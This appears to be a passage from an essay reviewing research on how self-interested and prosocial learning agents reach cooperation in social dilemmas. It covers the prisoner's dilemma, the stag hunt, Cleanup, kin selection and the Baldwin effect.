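More capable learners might also do worse. In a game that always lasts 100 rounds, a player's payoff is 1 higher if it defects in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. If both players expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds a good enough approximation to an endless game for networks this small. A network that could count rounds reliably might learn to defect at the end,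 and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

### What happens to a partner who never retaliates

A player that learned to cooperate in this way has learned to give the best reply. Suppose it meets Carla, who cooperates in every round whatever the other player does. Because she never retaliates, the best reply is to defect every time. The training that makes players cooperate with each other should therefore also make them exploit Carla.

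Weis and colleagues' results suggest that their players would defect against Carla too, though their discussion does not single out unconditional cooperators. The players learned to find the best reply to fixed strategies. Carla's strategy is fixed and very unlike tit-for-tat, and in training with mixed partners, players defected heavily once they had recognised a partner as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

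In a newer experiment, reported in *Cooperation without shared rewards via reciprocal Q-augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired an unconditionally cooperative agent with a selfish learner that used PPO, another standard algorithm. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 and mutual defection earned each 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 4 and left the other with 0. By the end of training, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish learner 3.7, which is close to complete exploitation.

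Morri and colleagues then had their agent defend itself by defecting for a set number of rounds whenever the partner's moves had reduced its reward by a certain amount. Otherwise it cooperated. The same kind of selfish learner came to cooperate with this agent, and the two earned a joint 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with only 2 for two PPO learners paired with each other. The selfish learner treated a partner well only if the partner would punish bad treatment.

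While cooperating, the punishing agent tried to increase its partner's payoff as well as its own, so it was not purely selfish. It estimated its partner's payoff by imagining itself in the partner's position. The experiment shows how a selfish learner responds to this kind of agent, but not that two selfish learners can reach cooperation by themselves.

Punishment helped less in a more complicated game. In CleanUp-lite, which Meulemans and colleagues introduced, two players collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Players are rewarded for collecting apples but not for cleaning, so each would rather leave the cleaning to the other. A player can also zap the other, freezing it briefly. When Morri and colleagues paired their agent with a PPO learner, the joint reward averaged 18 if the agent always cooperated and 16 if it punished, compared with 14 for two PPO learners.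 The results varied so much between runs that these differences are weak evidence, but they suggest that patient cooperation can sometimes benefit both players.

The view therefore fails as an account of kindness in the case where kindness matters most. Carla's partner has every reason to be grateful to her, and does not need to be careful because she does not hit back. Most people would expect a kind partner to treat her at least as well as someone who does hit back, but a player who learned only to give the best reply would treat her worse.

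### Institutions, and people with little to offer

A defender of the view can answer that societies protect trusting people by using laws, contracts and reputation to punish those who take advantage of them. A thief who would gain 1 by robbing Carla, but has an even chance of paying a fine of 3, loses 0.5 on average. Carla doesn't have to retaliate, because a court punishes the thief for her. The judge and the police may also act from self-interest, since they work for a salary and can lose their jobs if they take bribes. On this account, institutions supported by reciprocity can protect trusting people without anyone having to be kind.

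This view works well for dealings among strangers of roughly equal standing. People seldom come to harm by buying food from shopkeepers who don't love them. The view also fits Matthew Barnett's suggestion that people in a society with working laws learn that theft does not benefit them. Morri and colleagues' punishing agent resembles a simple institution because it is patient and predictable, and one such agent was enough to change how a selfish learner behaved.

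The answer gets weaker as power becomes more unequal. Suppose a strong player can help a weak one by lowering its own payoff by 1, and the weak player can return a benefit of at most g. Even if the weak player returns every favour, helping is in the strong player's interest only when δg is above 1. If g is 0.5, helping is never worthwhile, however long the players expect to interact. The benefit to the weak player doesn't affect this calculation, so a self-interested player would refuse whether that benefit was 2 or 200. A player with a prosocial preference would help if the benefit were large enough, even if g were 0.

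Threats have the same limitation as favours, because a strong player will respond to a threat only if the threatened harm could be worse for it than helping. Infants, animals and people not yet born have little to offer the strong and little to threaten them with.

A weak player who does have something to offer may still get poor terms. In the table above, a strong player who returns 60 percent of favours averages 1.4 and leaves the other with 0.2. If the weak player refuses, the strong one can look for another partner, and the weak player loses only the 0.2. Poor terms can be better than no dealings. In CleanUp-lite, the players trained by Meulemans and colleagues left naive partners with more of the cleaning, yet those partners earned more than they did alongside players trained by other methods.

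Weak players can improve their position by acting together. Ten workers who can each withhold 0.5 from an employer can jointly withhold 5, which may be enough to make the employer negotiate. Trade unions and elections give this power to people who would have little alone, and both could arise among entirely self-interested people. But infants and animals cannot join a union, so somebody else has to act for them.

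Self-interest may sometimes give people a reason to protect the helpless. Anybody can fall ill or become frail, so even selfish people could agree on rules that protect the sick and the old, just as they buy insurance against fire. This argument is weaker for infants, since no adult will be an infant again, though adults may want the next generation to support them in old age. It doesn't apply to most animals, and it gives someone who is confident of staying powerful no reason to agree to such rules. Protection for those left out depends on people who care about them and have enough power that others must take their wishes into account. A law against cruelty to animals can then restrain people who are indifferent to them, but it usually passes only because others care.

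## How often self-interested learners reach cooperation without help

Researchers helped the players who learned to shape each other, either by building in a forecast of the partner's learning or by choosing training partners that kept the players adaptable. A naive learner has neither kind of help and treats the other players as part of its surroundings. How often naive learners cooperate depends heavily on the game and on who they play with. Only about 6 percent of the selfish pairs that McAvoy and colleagues simulated came to cooperate, while in some newer experiments whole populations did.

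### Why cooperation is hard to learn

Cooperating lowers a learner's reward immediately and raises it later only if the partner reciprocates. A learner that tries cooperating once with a partner that has always defected gets a lower reward, and will probably go back to defecting before the partner, which is also learning, has seen enough examples to reciprocate.

The partner's learning also makes past experience unreliable. A learner may discover that cooperating earns more reward because its partner retaliates against defection. But the partner may meanwhile have drifted towards cooperating unconditionally, so that defecting now earns more. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that learners who adapt independently and simultaneously often become too greedy and end up in mutual defection.

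Even if both players stop changing their strategies, they may have settled on the worse of two equilibria, such as mutual defection in a long donation game.

### The stag hunt

A simpler game, the stag hunt, isolates the problem of competing equilibria. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3, whatever the other does.

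| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If your partner hunts stag, you get 4 by hunting stag too and only 3 by switching to hare, so you gain nothing by betraying them. The only reason to choose hare is the risk that your partner will. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call this motive fear and the temptation to exploit a cooperator greed. The donation game involves both fear and greed.

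Let p be the probability that a selfish hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. Hunting stag earns her 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so she hunts stag only if p is above 3/4. Now suppose she values the other hunter's payoff as much as her own. An outcome is worth 8 to her if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they choose differently. Hunting stag is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) on average and hunting hare is worth 3p + 6(1 − p), so she hunts stag if p is above 3/8. The threshold halves because she now counts the other hunter's gain, from 0 to 4, when she joins him in hunting stag.

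Partial concern for the other player also lowers the threshold. If she gives the other's payoff a weight of w, the threshold is 3/(4(1 + w)), which is 1/2 when w is 1/2.

The lower threshold widens the basin of attraction of stag hunting, meaning that more starting beliefs lead to it. Suppose each hunter starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt stag, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then adjusts it to what the other does. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt stag and grow more confident that the other will too. If both start below, they settle on hare. If they start on different sides, the result depends on how fast each adjusts.

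| | Certain to settle on stag | Certain to settle on hare | Depends on how fast each adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunters selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One values both payoffs equally | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both value both payoffs equally | 39% | 14% | 47% |

The game has the same two equilibria in every row, and the preference only makes the better one easier to reach. An evolved bias towards concern for others might do the same for people.

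*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proves that more concern for the other player widens this basin in all two-player games of this kind. It also proves that if even one player's concern is strong enough, learning can settle only on stag. In the game above, that player would have to care only about the other's payoff.

They tested the idea on pairs of learners that used policy gradients, a method that makes an action more likely if it has led to higher payoffs. The payoff was 2 for hunting stag together and 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. They trained 300 pairs in each condition for 400 rounds. Selfish pairs often failed to hunt together, and they did worse as the payoff for hunting alone fell. Making just one player weigh both payoffs equally helped almost as much as making both players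 do so. That player hunted stag regularly, which made it safe for the selfish partner to join in, and the partner learned to do so.

The prosocial player also gains from its concern for its partner, because it ends up with 2 instead of 1. In the donation game, by contrast, a player who helps a constant defector only loses. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial learner may be open to exploitation in a social dilemma, and that even in a stag hunt a learner does better by being selfish if its partner adapts too little.

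One prosocial player also had less influence in larger groups. In groups of five, a prosocial player made it much more likely that the whole group would hunt if the players formed a star with that player in the middle, linked to all the others, but made little difference if all five were linked to each other. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest effort. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high.

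Some cooperative solutions were hard to find by chance. In a version of the stag hunt on a small grid, two players could catch the stag only by stepping on it at the same moment, and a player who stepped on it alone lost points. When the stag ran away from them, players who moved at random hardly ever reached it together, so they never learned to hunt it. Concern for a partner does not help in such cases, because the learner never finds the cooperative solution.

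### When scarcity leads to aggression

In the donation game and the basic stag hunt, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which a learner has to discover a series of moves to cooperate. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

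The players were deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward from each move and usually choose the move with the highest estimate. Each treated the other as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often where apples grew back slowly and hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed the rate of firing, it almost always increased it.

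In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, both get a reward if the other is close enough. Wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint catch was larger and when the partner could share it from further away. The wolves learned to cooperate without an added preference for cooperation, but Leibo and colleagues had set rewards that favored it.

When the researchers matched cooperative and uncooperative policies against each other, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in both games. Yet learners with a greater capacity for complex strategies cooperated less in Gathering, however scarce the apples were, and more in Wolfpack, according to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. A likely reason is that shooting a rival takes more skill than picking apples, whereas hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. If so,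 greater ability helps a learner find the harder strategy, whether that strategy is cooperative or aggressive.

These experiments are nearly ten years old and used very small networks, so we can't use how often their players fired to predict how current systems would behave. But they show why we can't predict what behavior a learner will find from a payoff table alone.

### How much the future has to count

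*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for cooperation to last among selfish learners. Each learner keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. A reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, so γ plays the same role in the calculations as δ, the chance of another round.

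If the learners cannot respond to what happened before, the only true equilibrium of the donation game is mutual defection. Two learners that start with high estimates of the payoff from cooperating may still cooperate most of the time if they rarely experiment. While both cooperate, defecting gradually starts to look better. When both switch to defecting, they earn nothing and soon switch back. With b = 2 and c = 1, this pattern can occur only if they choose at random in less than about 29 percent of rounds. Geng and colleagues do not count the pattern as learned cooperation, because defecting was the better action and the learners had tried it too rarely to find out.

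Cooperation can be stable if each learner remembers the previous round. The most robust policy they found is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects once. She gains an extra c in that round. In the next round both defect, which costs her the b − c she would otherwise have earned, and then both cooperate again. Defecting is therefore a mistake when γ(b − c) > c, which gives

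γ > c/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be above 1/4. With b = 2 and c = 1, it would have to be above 1, which is impossible. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 a round later, which counts for less, so such brief punishment doesn't deter her. McAvoy, Meulemans and Weis and their colleagues used b = 2 and c = 1 in many of their simulations, which rules out this route to cooperation there.

Tit-for-tat fails a stricter test. Two tit-for-tat players have no reason to change while both are cooperating, but learners that experiment also find out what happens after a defection. Retaliating against an accidental defection starts a run of alternating defections that lowers both players' payoffs, so a patient learner learns to forgive and stops playing tit-for-tat. A harsher policy, which never cooperates again after a partner's defection, passes the test when γ is above c/b, but it breaks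 down when learners value the future highly and seldom experiment.

Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, starting from learners that preferred to defect in every situation. The learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift, although no one had programmed that strategy in. The researchers also derived conditions for other arrangements in which players need not remember a particular partner.

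| Arrangement | Condition for stable cooperation | With the numbers in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Players see a partner's reputation with probability q | γq > c/b | γq must be above 0.2, and is about 0.9 |
| Any defection lowers the benefit of cooperating from b₁ to b₂ until both cooperate | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ must be above 1/3 |
| Groups of k players share a fund that multiplies contributions by r₁ in good times and r₂ in bad times | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) | groups can have at most 4 members |

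Players in the reputation simulation had some help, because they always defected against partners with a bad reputation and had to learn only whether to cooperate with those who had a good one. In the shared-fund simulations, groups of three learned to cooperate, and cooperation became less common as groups grew.

With γ at 0.999, a reward almost 700 rounds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The simulated learners were therefore far more patient than these formulas require, and learners close to the thresholds might reach cooperation much less often.

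Cooperation can also be hard to reach even when it is stable. In the repeated donation game, always defecting is still an equilibrium when win-stay, lose-shift is stable too. The learners escaped defection because they based each update on only 64 experiences, so cooperating sometimes looked better by luck. In a separate stag hunt, learners that used smaller samples switched to cooperation sooner, while those that used large samples stayed stuck in defection. The payoffs in this stag hunt favoured cooperation, because a selfish player should hunt stag whenever she thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to do so.

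### Changing partners

Learners can escape mutual defection through luck in sampling or by meeting new partners. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, simulated 50 selfish learners whose policies depended only on the previous round. The learners played repeated games in pairs, and after each game they adjusted their policies slightly in the direction that would have raised their own payoff. In one condition they kept the same partner throughout, and in the other the researchers reshuffled the pairs after every game.

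In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection paid 1, learners with fixed partners began defecting almost at once and kept defecting. Learners with changing partners also moved towards defection at first, but later came to cooperate. Merrill and McAvoy averaged the results over ten runs and found the same advantage for changing partners in three other games. In one of these, where mutual defection damaged the environment and gave everyone −5, fixed pairs learned to cooperate about two-thirds of the time, while the population with changing partners learned to cooperate fully.

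Merrill and McAvoy credit forgiving players, who often cooperate even after a partner has defected. Forgiveness could help by giving defectors a reason to change. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, and a constant defector meets a player who always cooperates after cooperation and one time in three after defection. If the defector cooperates once, it loses 1 but raises its chance of getting 2 in the next round from 1/3 to 1, an expected gain of about 1.33. With a partner who always defects, it would lose 1 and gain nothing. A forgiving player in a fixed pair with a defector soon learns to defect, but in a mixed population it also meets players who cooperate, so it may stay forgiving long enough to change others.

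Merrill and McAvoy cite two earlier studies in which selfish learners with random partners ended up defecting. They suggest that the cause may have been single-round games, too little training, or Q-learning. Geng and colleagues' learners also used Q-learning but learned to cooperate in repeated games, so the single-round games seem a more likely cause than Q-learning. Players who meet for one round cannot respond to each other's moves, whereas Merrill and McAvoy's learners played a repeated game with each new partner.

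Very small populations mostly ended in defection, but those with ten or more members began to cooperate consistently. Populations earned the least when their starting policies were most extreme. Players with these policies were almost certain to cooperate or to defect in each situation, so they were slow to change. Populations of neural networks cooperated consistently when they started from fairly extreme policies, but often failed to cooperate when their starting policies were spread more evenly.

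Cooperation also took a long time. In one run that Merrill and McAvoy describe, extortionate players still dominated after 20,000 rounds of learning, but by round 100,000 most players had become forgiving. The pace depends partly on how much the learners adjust their strategies after each game, but a child who played ten long games a day would need about 27 years to play 100,000. The experiment shows that selfish learners can find cooperation without help, but it doesn't explain how children find it so quickly.

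### Putting concern for others into the reward

Researchers can make cooperation easier to find by changing what a learner wants. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learners a dislike of unequal rewards, an idea from behavioural economics. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for fairness with a concern for the other player's reward. If a learner expects a total reward of x for itself and y for its partner, its satisfaction is

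u = (αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on its own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger dislike of inequality. In one game the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If the two players share eight apples equally, u is 4. If the learner gets all eight it is only about 0.02, and if the partner gets them all it is about 1.3. These learners thus put more weight on their partner's reward than on their own, and they strongly preferred an equal division to either extreme.

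Wei and colleagues tested them in Cleanup, a larger game that, like CleanUp-lite, involves cleaning a river and picking apples. They trained pairs with A2C for 50,000 games and repeated this ten times. Both players did a fair share of the cleaning in six of the ten runs in the normal version, and in nine of ten in a hard version where half of all attempts to clean failed. With inequity aversion alone, both players cleaned in three runs in the normal version and two in the hard version.

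In every run with selfish pairs, one player cleaned and the other collected nearly all the apples. The same thing happened when both players received the average of their rewards, so that each player's apples counted equally. This equal weighting made the better equilibrium easier to reach in the stag hunt, but here it left learners with an inefficient division of labour, because without a preference for fairness, a player's reward is the same whoever gets the apples. In the hard version, pairs with both preferences earned about 70 percent more in total than pairs who shared their rewards.

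Wei and colleagues built these preferences in and chose their strengths by trying several values. They gave both players in each pair the same preferences and report that their learners tended not to punish free riders. A selfish partner might therefore exploit such a learner, just as it would exploit Carla, who always cooperates. The same approach also earned the most in a second game, where players could use up the apples for good, but they compared the methods from only one random starting point.

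Rewards that designers set by hand can also stop working when circumstances change. Altmann and colleagues report that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, and that a method in which players learn how much to reward each other failed once the payoffs were rescaled. In their own method, players exchange information about their rewards and adjust them by the difference. Suppose one player defects against a cooperator in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and the cooperator's average so far equals its latest payoff. The defector would normally get 2 and the cooperator −1, but the exchange swaps these rewards. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even if all the payoffs are doubled. Altmann and colleagues do not claim that learning will always reach cooperation under these rewards. Every player must also take part in the exchange,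 and a selfish player with a choice would refuse whenever it had just exploited someone.

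## Whether selection over generations can make cooperation easier to learn

Wei and colleagues chose by hand how much their learners cared about fairness and about a partner's reward. In animals, selection over generations might set these preferences instead. It could favour learners that start with some concern for others, or learners that try cooperating early. Simulations can show when selection would produce such biases and how much the biases would speed up learning.

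### How learning can guide selection

Learning does not change the genes an animal passes on, but in 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that it can still affect which genes spread. If animals survive by learning a useful behaviour, those born with part of it will learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations, more of the behaviour may become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

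Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. The network is useful only if all 20 settings are right, so 19 correct settings are worth no more than none. Selection alone therefore can't approach the solution step by step, and can only find it by chance among 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

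Hinton and Nowlan then allowed a third kind of gene, which left its connection open for the organism to set by learning. To learn, the organism set all its open connections at random on each trial and stopped if it found the right combination. Organisms that found it earlier had more offspring.

Suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten that are left open to learning. One guess in 1,024 is right, so its chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials is about 62 percent. With only five open genes, it needs 32 guesses on average and almost never fails. Each further correct gene halves the expected number of guesses, so learning lets selection favor organisms with more correct genes even before they have the full set.

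Selection never solved the problem without learning. With learning, wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations, according to Houghton's (2024) summary in *Cooperation as well as learning*. About 55 percent of the remaining genes were correct and 45 percent were open. There was little pressure to replace the open genes, because an organism that needs 32 guesses has a fitness of 19.4, compared with 20 for one born with the solution.

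For this reason Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulations showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect also requires the learned solution to become innate. They ran the simulation many more times, continuing each run until all the organisms in the population were genetically identical. The whole solution became innate in about 17 percent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They put the chance of this happening without learning at about one in 10 million. They also found it less likely when learning is very easy, because organisms with several open genes then do almost as well as those with none. If social behaviour evolved in a similar way, we might expect children to be born ready to learn it quickly but still have much of it to learn.

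An evolved readiness to learn cooperation could be invisible at birth. In recent simulations, researchers selected neural networks by how well they performed after a short period of training, but passed on only their settings from before training. Even after thousands of generations, the new networks performed no better before training than other untrained networks. But they learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals in 148 passes through the examples, while networks without this history needed about 1,600. Each network learned alone, so the simulations tested the speed of learning and did not test cooperation.

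A bias towards trying cooperation could have a similar effect. In the earlier example, two habitual defectors each try tit-for-tat in one game out of a hundred. If they play 300 games together, there is a 3 percent chance that they both try it in the same game at least once. If one of them is born with a tendency to try it in one game out of ten, the chance rises to 26 percent. If both are born with that tendency, it rises to 95 percent.

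The first player born with this tendency benefits even though her partner lacks it. Trying tit-for-tat alone lowers her payoff by about 26 over the 300 games, but the pair now cooperates in 41 of them on average, and each of those is worth 10 to her. Selection can therefore strengthen the tendency gradually. The calculation depends on her keeping the same partner, because she recovers her losses only in later games with him.

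Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that an organism must be able to recognise success before learning can guide selection. A selfish player recognises mutual cooperation as a success because it brings her a higher payoff. She gets no such signal when she makes someone happy and receives nothing in return. The Baldwin effect could therefore explain why cooperation is learned quickly, but it could speed up the learning of kindness only in a learner that already found the welfare of others rewarding.

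Houghton's own simulation tests whether cooperation can guide selection as learning does. Its agents have only right and wrong genes, and a group of four succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes per agent rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly towards 20. Social animals may therefore have an easier path to complex adaptations, and Houghton suggests that a better ability to cooperate could be one of them. But the agents pooled their abilities from the start, so the simulation does not explain how cooperation began.

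### A rule that weighs fairness and joint payoff

McAvoy and colleagues let selection act on the learning rule itself. They compared the selfish rule, under which few pairs came to cooperate, with one they call fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner also makes small random changes to its policy, but it judges each change by either efficiency, accepting it if it raises the two players' combined payoff, or fairness, accepting it if it brings their payoffs closer together.

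The gap between the players' average payoffs, d, determines which objective it uses. The probability of using efficiency is

ω = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. McAvoy and colleagues set σ to 0.1 in the donation game. When both players earn the same, ω is 1 and only the combined payoff counts. At a gap of 0.1, ω is about 0.61, and at a gap of 0.3 it is only 0.01. A team learner therefore works for the common good while payoffs are nearly equal, and turns to fairness as soon as either player gets ahead.

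Most pairs of a team learner and a selfish learner ended in mutual cooperation, even when the benefit of cooperating was only slightly larger than its cost. Team learners also escaped from a start in which both players always defected, which selfish pairs never did. Both players earn 0 in that situation, so the team learner judges changes by efficiency and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff slightly, but it can now make its cooperation depend on what the partner does. Once cooperating raises the selfish partner's own payoff, the partner learns to cooperate too.

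Neither objective works alone. Learners that valued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected. Those that valued only fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with self-interest did about as badly as purely selfish ones.

Unlike a selfish player, a team learner should also learn to cooperate with Carla, who always cooperates, because exploiting her would lower the players' combined payoff and make their payoffs unequal. A team learner does much less for someone who cannot return a favour. If it helps such a person in 5 percent of rounds, its payoff averages −0.05 and the other person's averages 0.1. At that gap of 0.15, the learner already judges two out of three changes by fairness, which favours helping less. The rule treats a partner who is unable to help the same as one who refuses.

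### Why the pace of selection matters

On the longer timescale, each learning rule spreads according to the average payoff of the players who use it. Selfish learning can die out even though a selfish learner always earns at least as much as a team learner it is paired with. The invented payoffs below show how. The first number in each cell is for a short period of learning and the second for a long one.

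| | Partner is a selfish learner | Partner is a team learner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner earns | 0.35, then 0.06 | 0.55, then 0.94 |
| Team learner earns | 0.30, then 0.90 | 0.50, then 0.98 |

After a short period, the selfish learner earns more with either kind of partner, and its rule spreads. After a long period, most pairs of selfish learners have ended up defecting against each other. A rare team learner in a selfish population then earns 0.90, while the selfish learners around it earn 0.06. Once team learners are common, they earn 0.98 and a selfish learner earns 0.94. The selfish learner still earns more than its own partner, but selection depends on how its earnings compare with those of the whole population.

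In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations of the donation game, selfish learning won if selection acted on the learning rules after fewer than about 20 learning steps. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. Beyond about 60 steps, team learning won even if only one player in a thousand used it at first. Selfish learning therefore wins when learning rules change about as fast as policies do, because selection then favors the immediate gains from exploiting a partner before the harm from mutual defection appears.

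Genes change far more slowly than a person's behaviour, so genetic evolution counts as slow if partnerships last long enough. Cultural evolution may not, because people who copy whoever did best last week could spread selfish habits that would have served them badly over a year. Sixty steps may also be a long time for a real learner. Each simulated step compares payoffs over a whole repeated game, which lasts 1,000 rounds on average, and the simulated learner always judges correctly whether a change would be an improvement.

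Selection did not favour fairness in every game. In the hero game, players do best by making different choices, and one of the two choices pays more. Selfish pairs reached the highest combined payoff but often divided it unequally. Pairs with a team learner took turns, which was fairer but earned no more on average, so team learning could not spread. Selection favoured team learning in the games where selfish pairs were likely to get stuck with low payoffs. This supports part of Soares's argument, since a concern for fairness was favoured only when it increased the average payoff of those who had it.

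### What people do against an extorter

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one. Students earned most by cooperating in every round, and the incentive to do so was the same against both programs. Full cooperation gave both players equal payoffs against the generous program, but it gave the extortionate program much more than the student, who could equalise the payoffs only by defecting.

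| | First three rounds | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the strongly generous program | 31.3% | 85.4% |
| Cooperation with the strongly extortionate program | 31.3% | 33.3% |

A learner that accepted every change that raised its own payoff should have learned to cooperate with both programs. The difference was smaller with milder versions of the programs and could have been due to chance. It disappeared when players knew in advance that their partner was a computer, which agrees with the earlier finding that people give in to extortion from machines.

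McAvoy and colleagues conclude that selfish learning cannot explain this behaviour and that fairness matters to people. The data show that the simple selfish rule is wrong for these students, although there were only 16 in each of the two strong conditions. But a more far-sighted selfish player might also refuse to cooperate with an extorter in the hope that it would give way, and would have less reason to hope for this from a machine. The experiment also gives little support to the other half of the rule, the concern for efficiency. Cooperating raised the combined payoff in both conditions, so this concern cannot explain why students held back from cooperating in one of them.

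### Rewards selected by the success of a group

In those simulations, selection acted on only two ready-made learning rules. In an earlier experiment, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), selection shaped the reward itself. Groups of five played either the river-cleaning game Cleanup or Harvest, a game where apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too fast destroy the supply.

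Each player had two neural networks. The policy network chose its moves. The reward network took every player's recent rewards as input and could add a bonus or penalty to the player's own reward, so the success of others could raise or lower it. Selection adjusted the reward networks over the long term, while the policy networks learned from the combined reward.

| Reward network | How the researchers formed groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
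|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperative players together | No better | No better |
| One per player, selected on that player's earnings | At random | No better | Somewhat better |
| One per player, selected on that player's earnings | Cooperative players together | Very high | Very high |
| One per group, selected on the group's total earnings | At random | Very high | Very high |

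The scores are total rewards for the group. In Harvest, a group scores 400 when its players pick apples as fast as they can. The last two arrangements did about as well as the dislike of inequality that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

In the controls, concern for others could evolve, but the reward networks tended to become selfish when groups were formed randomly and selection acted on individuals. A simpler game shows why. Suppose each of five players can clean, which loses her 1 point but gives everybody, including her, 0.5. If all five clean, each earns 1.5. If one stops, she earns 2 and the others earn 1 each, so selection within the group favours her. But if all five share the same reward network, they will tend to clean together or not at all. Selection then favours networks that lead to cleaning, because the group earns 7.5 in total when all five clean and 0 when none do.

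The reward networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, players only needed to find the success of others rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated preference, which Wang and colleagues suggest discouraged players from taking too many apples. Selection has an advantage over design here, because a designer would have to work out the right preference for each game.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about how easy cooperation is to learn. When a successful policy network replaced another, the copy kept everything the original had learned, whereas a child doesn't inherit her parents' experience. The experiment therefore does not show how fast a new learner would cooperate if it inherited only the reward network. The players could also see exactly what others had earned, but people have to infer how others feel and connect that to their own rewards.

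### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

When agents share a reward network, the benefits of helping go to others who also help. The same happens in nature when animals help their relatives, because relatives often inherit the same genes. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how closely related they have to be for helping to evolve.

Suppose a gene leads its carriers to pay c to give a partner b. With probability r, the partner has inherited the same version of the gene from a recent common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, of whom a fraction x are helpers. A helper then earns b(r + (1 − r)x) − c on average, and a player without the gene earns b(1 − r)x. The helper does better when

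rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, and r is the relatedness of the two individuals, which is 1/2 for a parent and child or for full siblings, and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection can therefore favour helping a full sibling when the benefit is more than twice the cost, and a first cousin when it is more than eight times the cost. The threshold for r is c/b, the same as for the chance of another round and for the weight w that a kind player gives to others.

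Unlike reciprocity, kin selection does not require the recipient to give anything back, so it can favour helping infants, whom self-interested players have little reason to protect. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) found that it can work even in a simulated ecosystem with no programmed measure of fitness. Parents evolved to feed their infants, to their own disadvantage, in environments where the young could hardly survive alone. This depended on parents recognising their kin and on relatives staying near one another.

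*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds Hamilton's rule into the reward. Inclusive fitness is a measure of reproductive success that counts an individual's effect on its relatives. Each learner has a string of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes on which they match. Two learners with the strings 1111 and 1110 have an h of 3/4. In a donation game, h has the same role as w, and cooperating is the better choice when h is above c/b.

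In one experiment, 64 learners with different genes all played each other. They could identify each partner but not its genes, and had no memory of its past behaviour. They learned to cooperate with partners whose h was above c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the added reward, they all defected. In a second experiment, the learners could not tell partners apart, so they had to use one strategy for all of them. They cooperated more when most of their partners came from their own community, whose members had identical genes.

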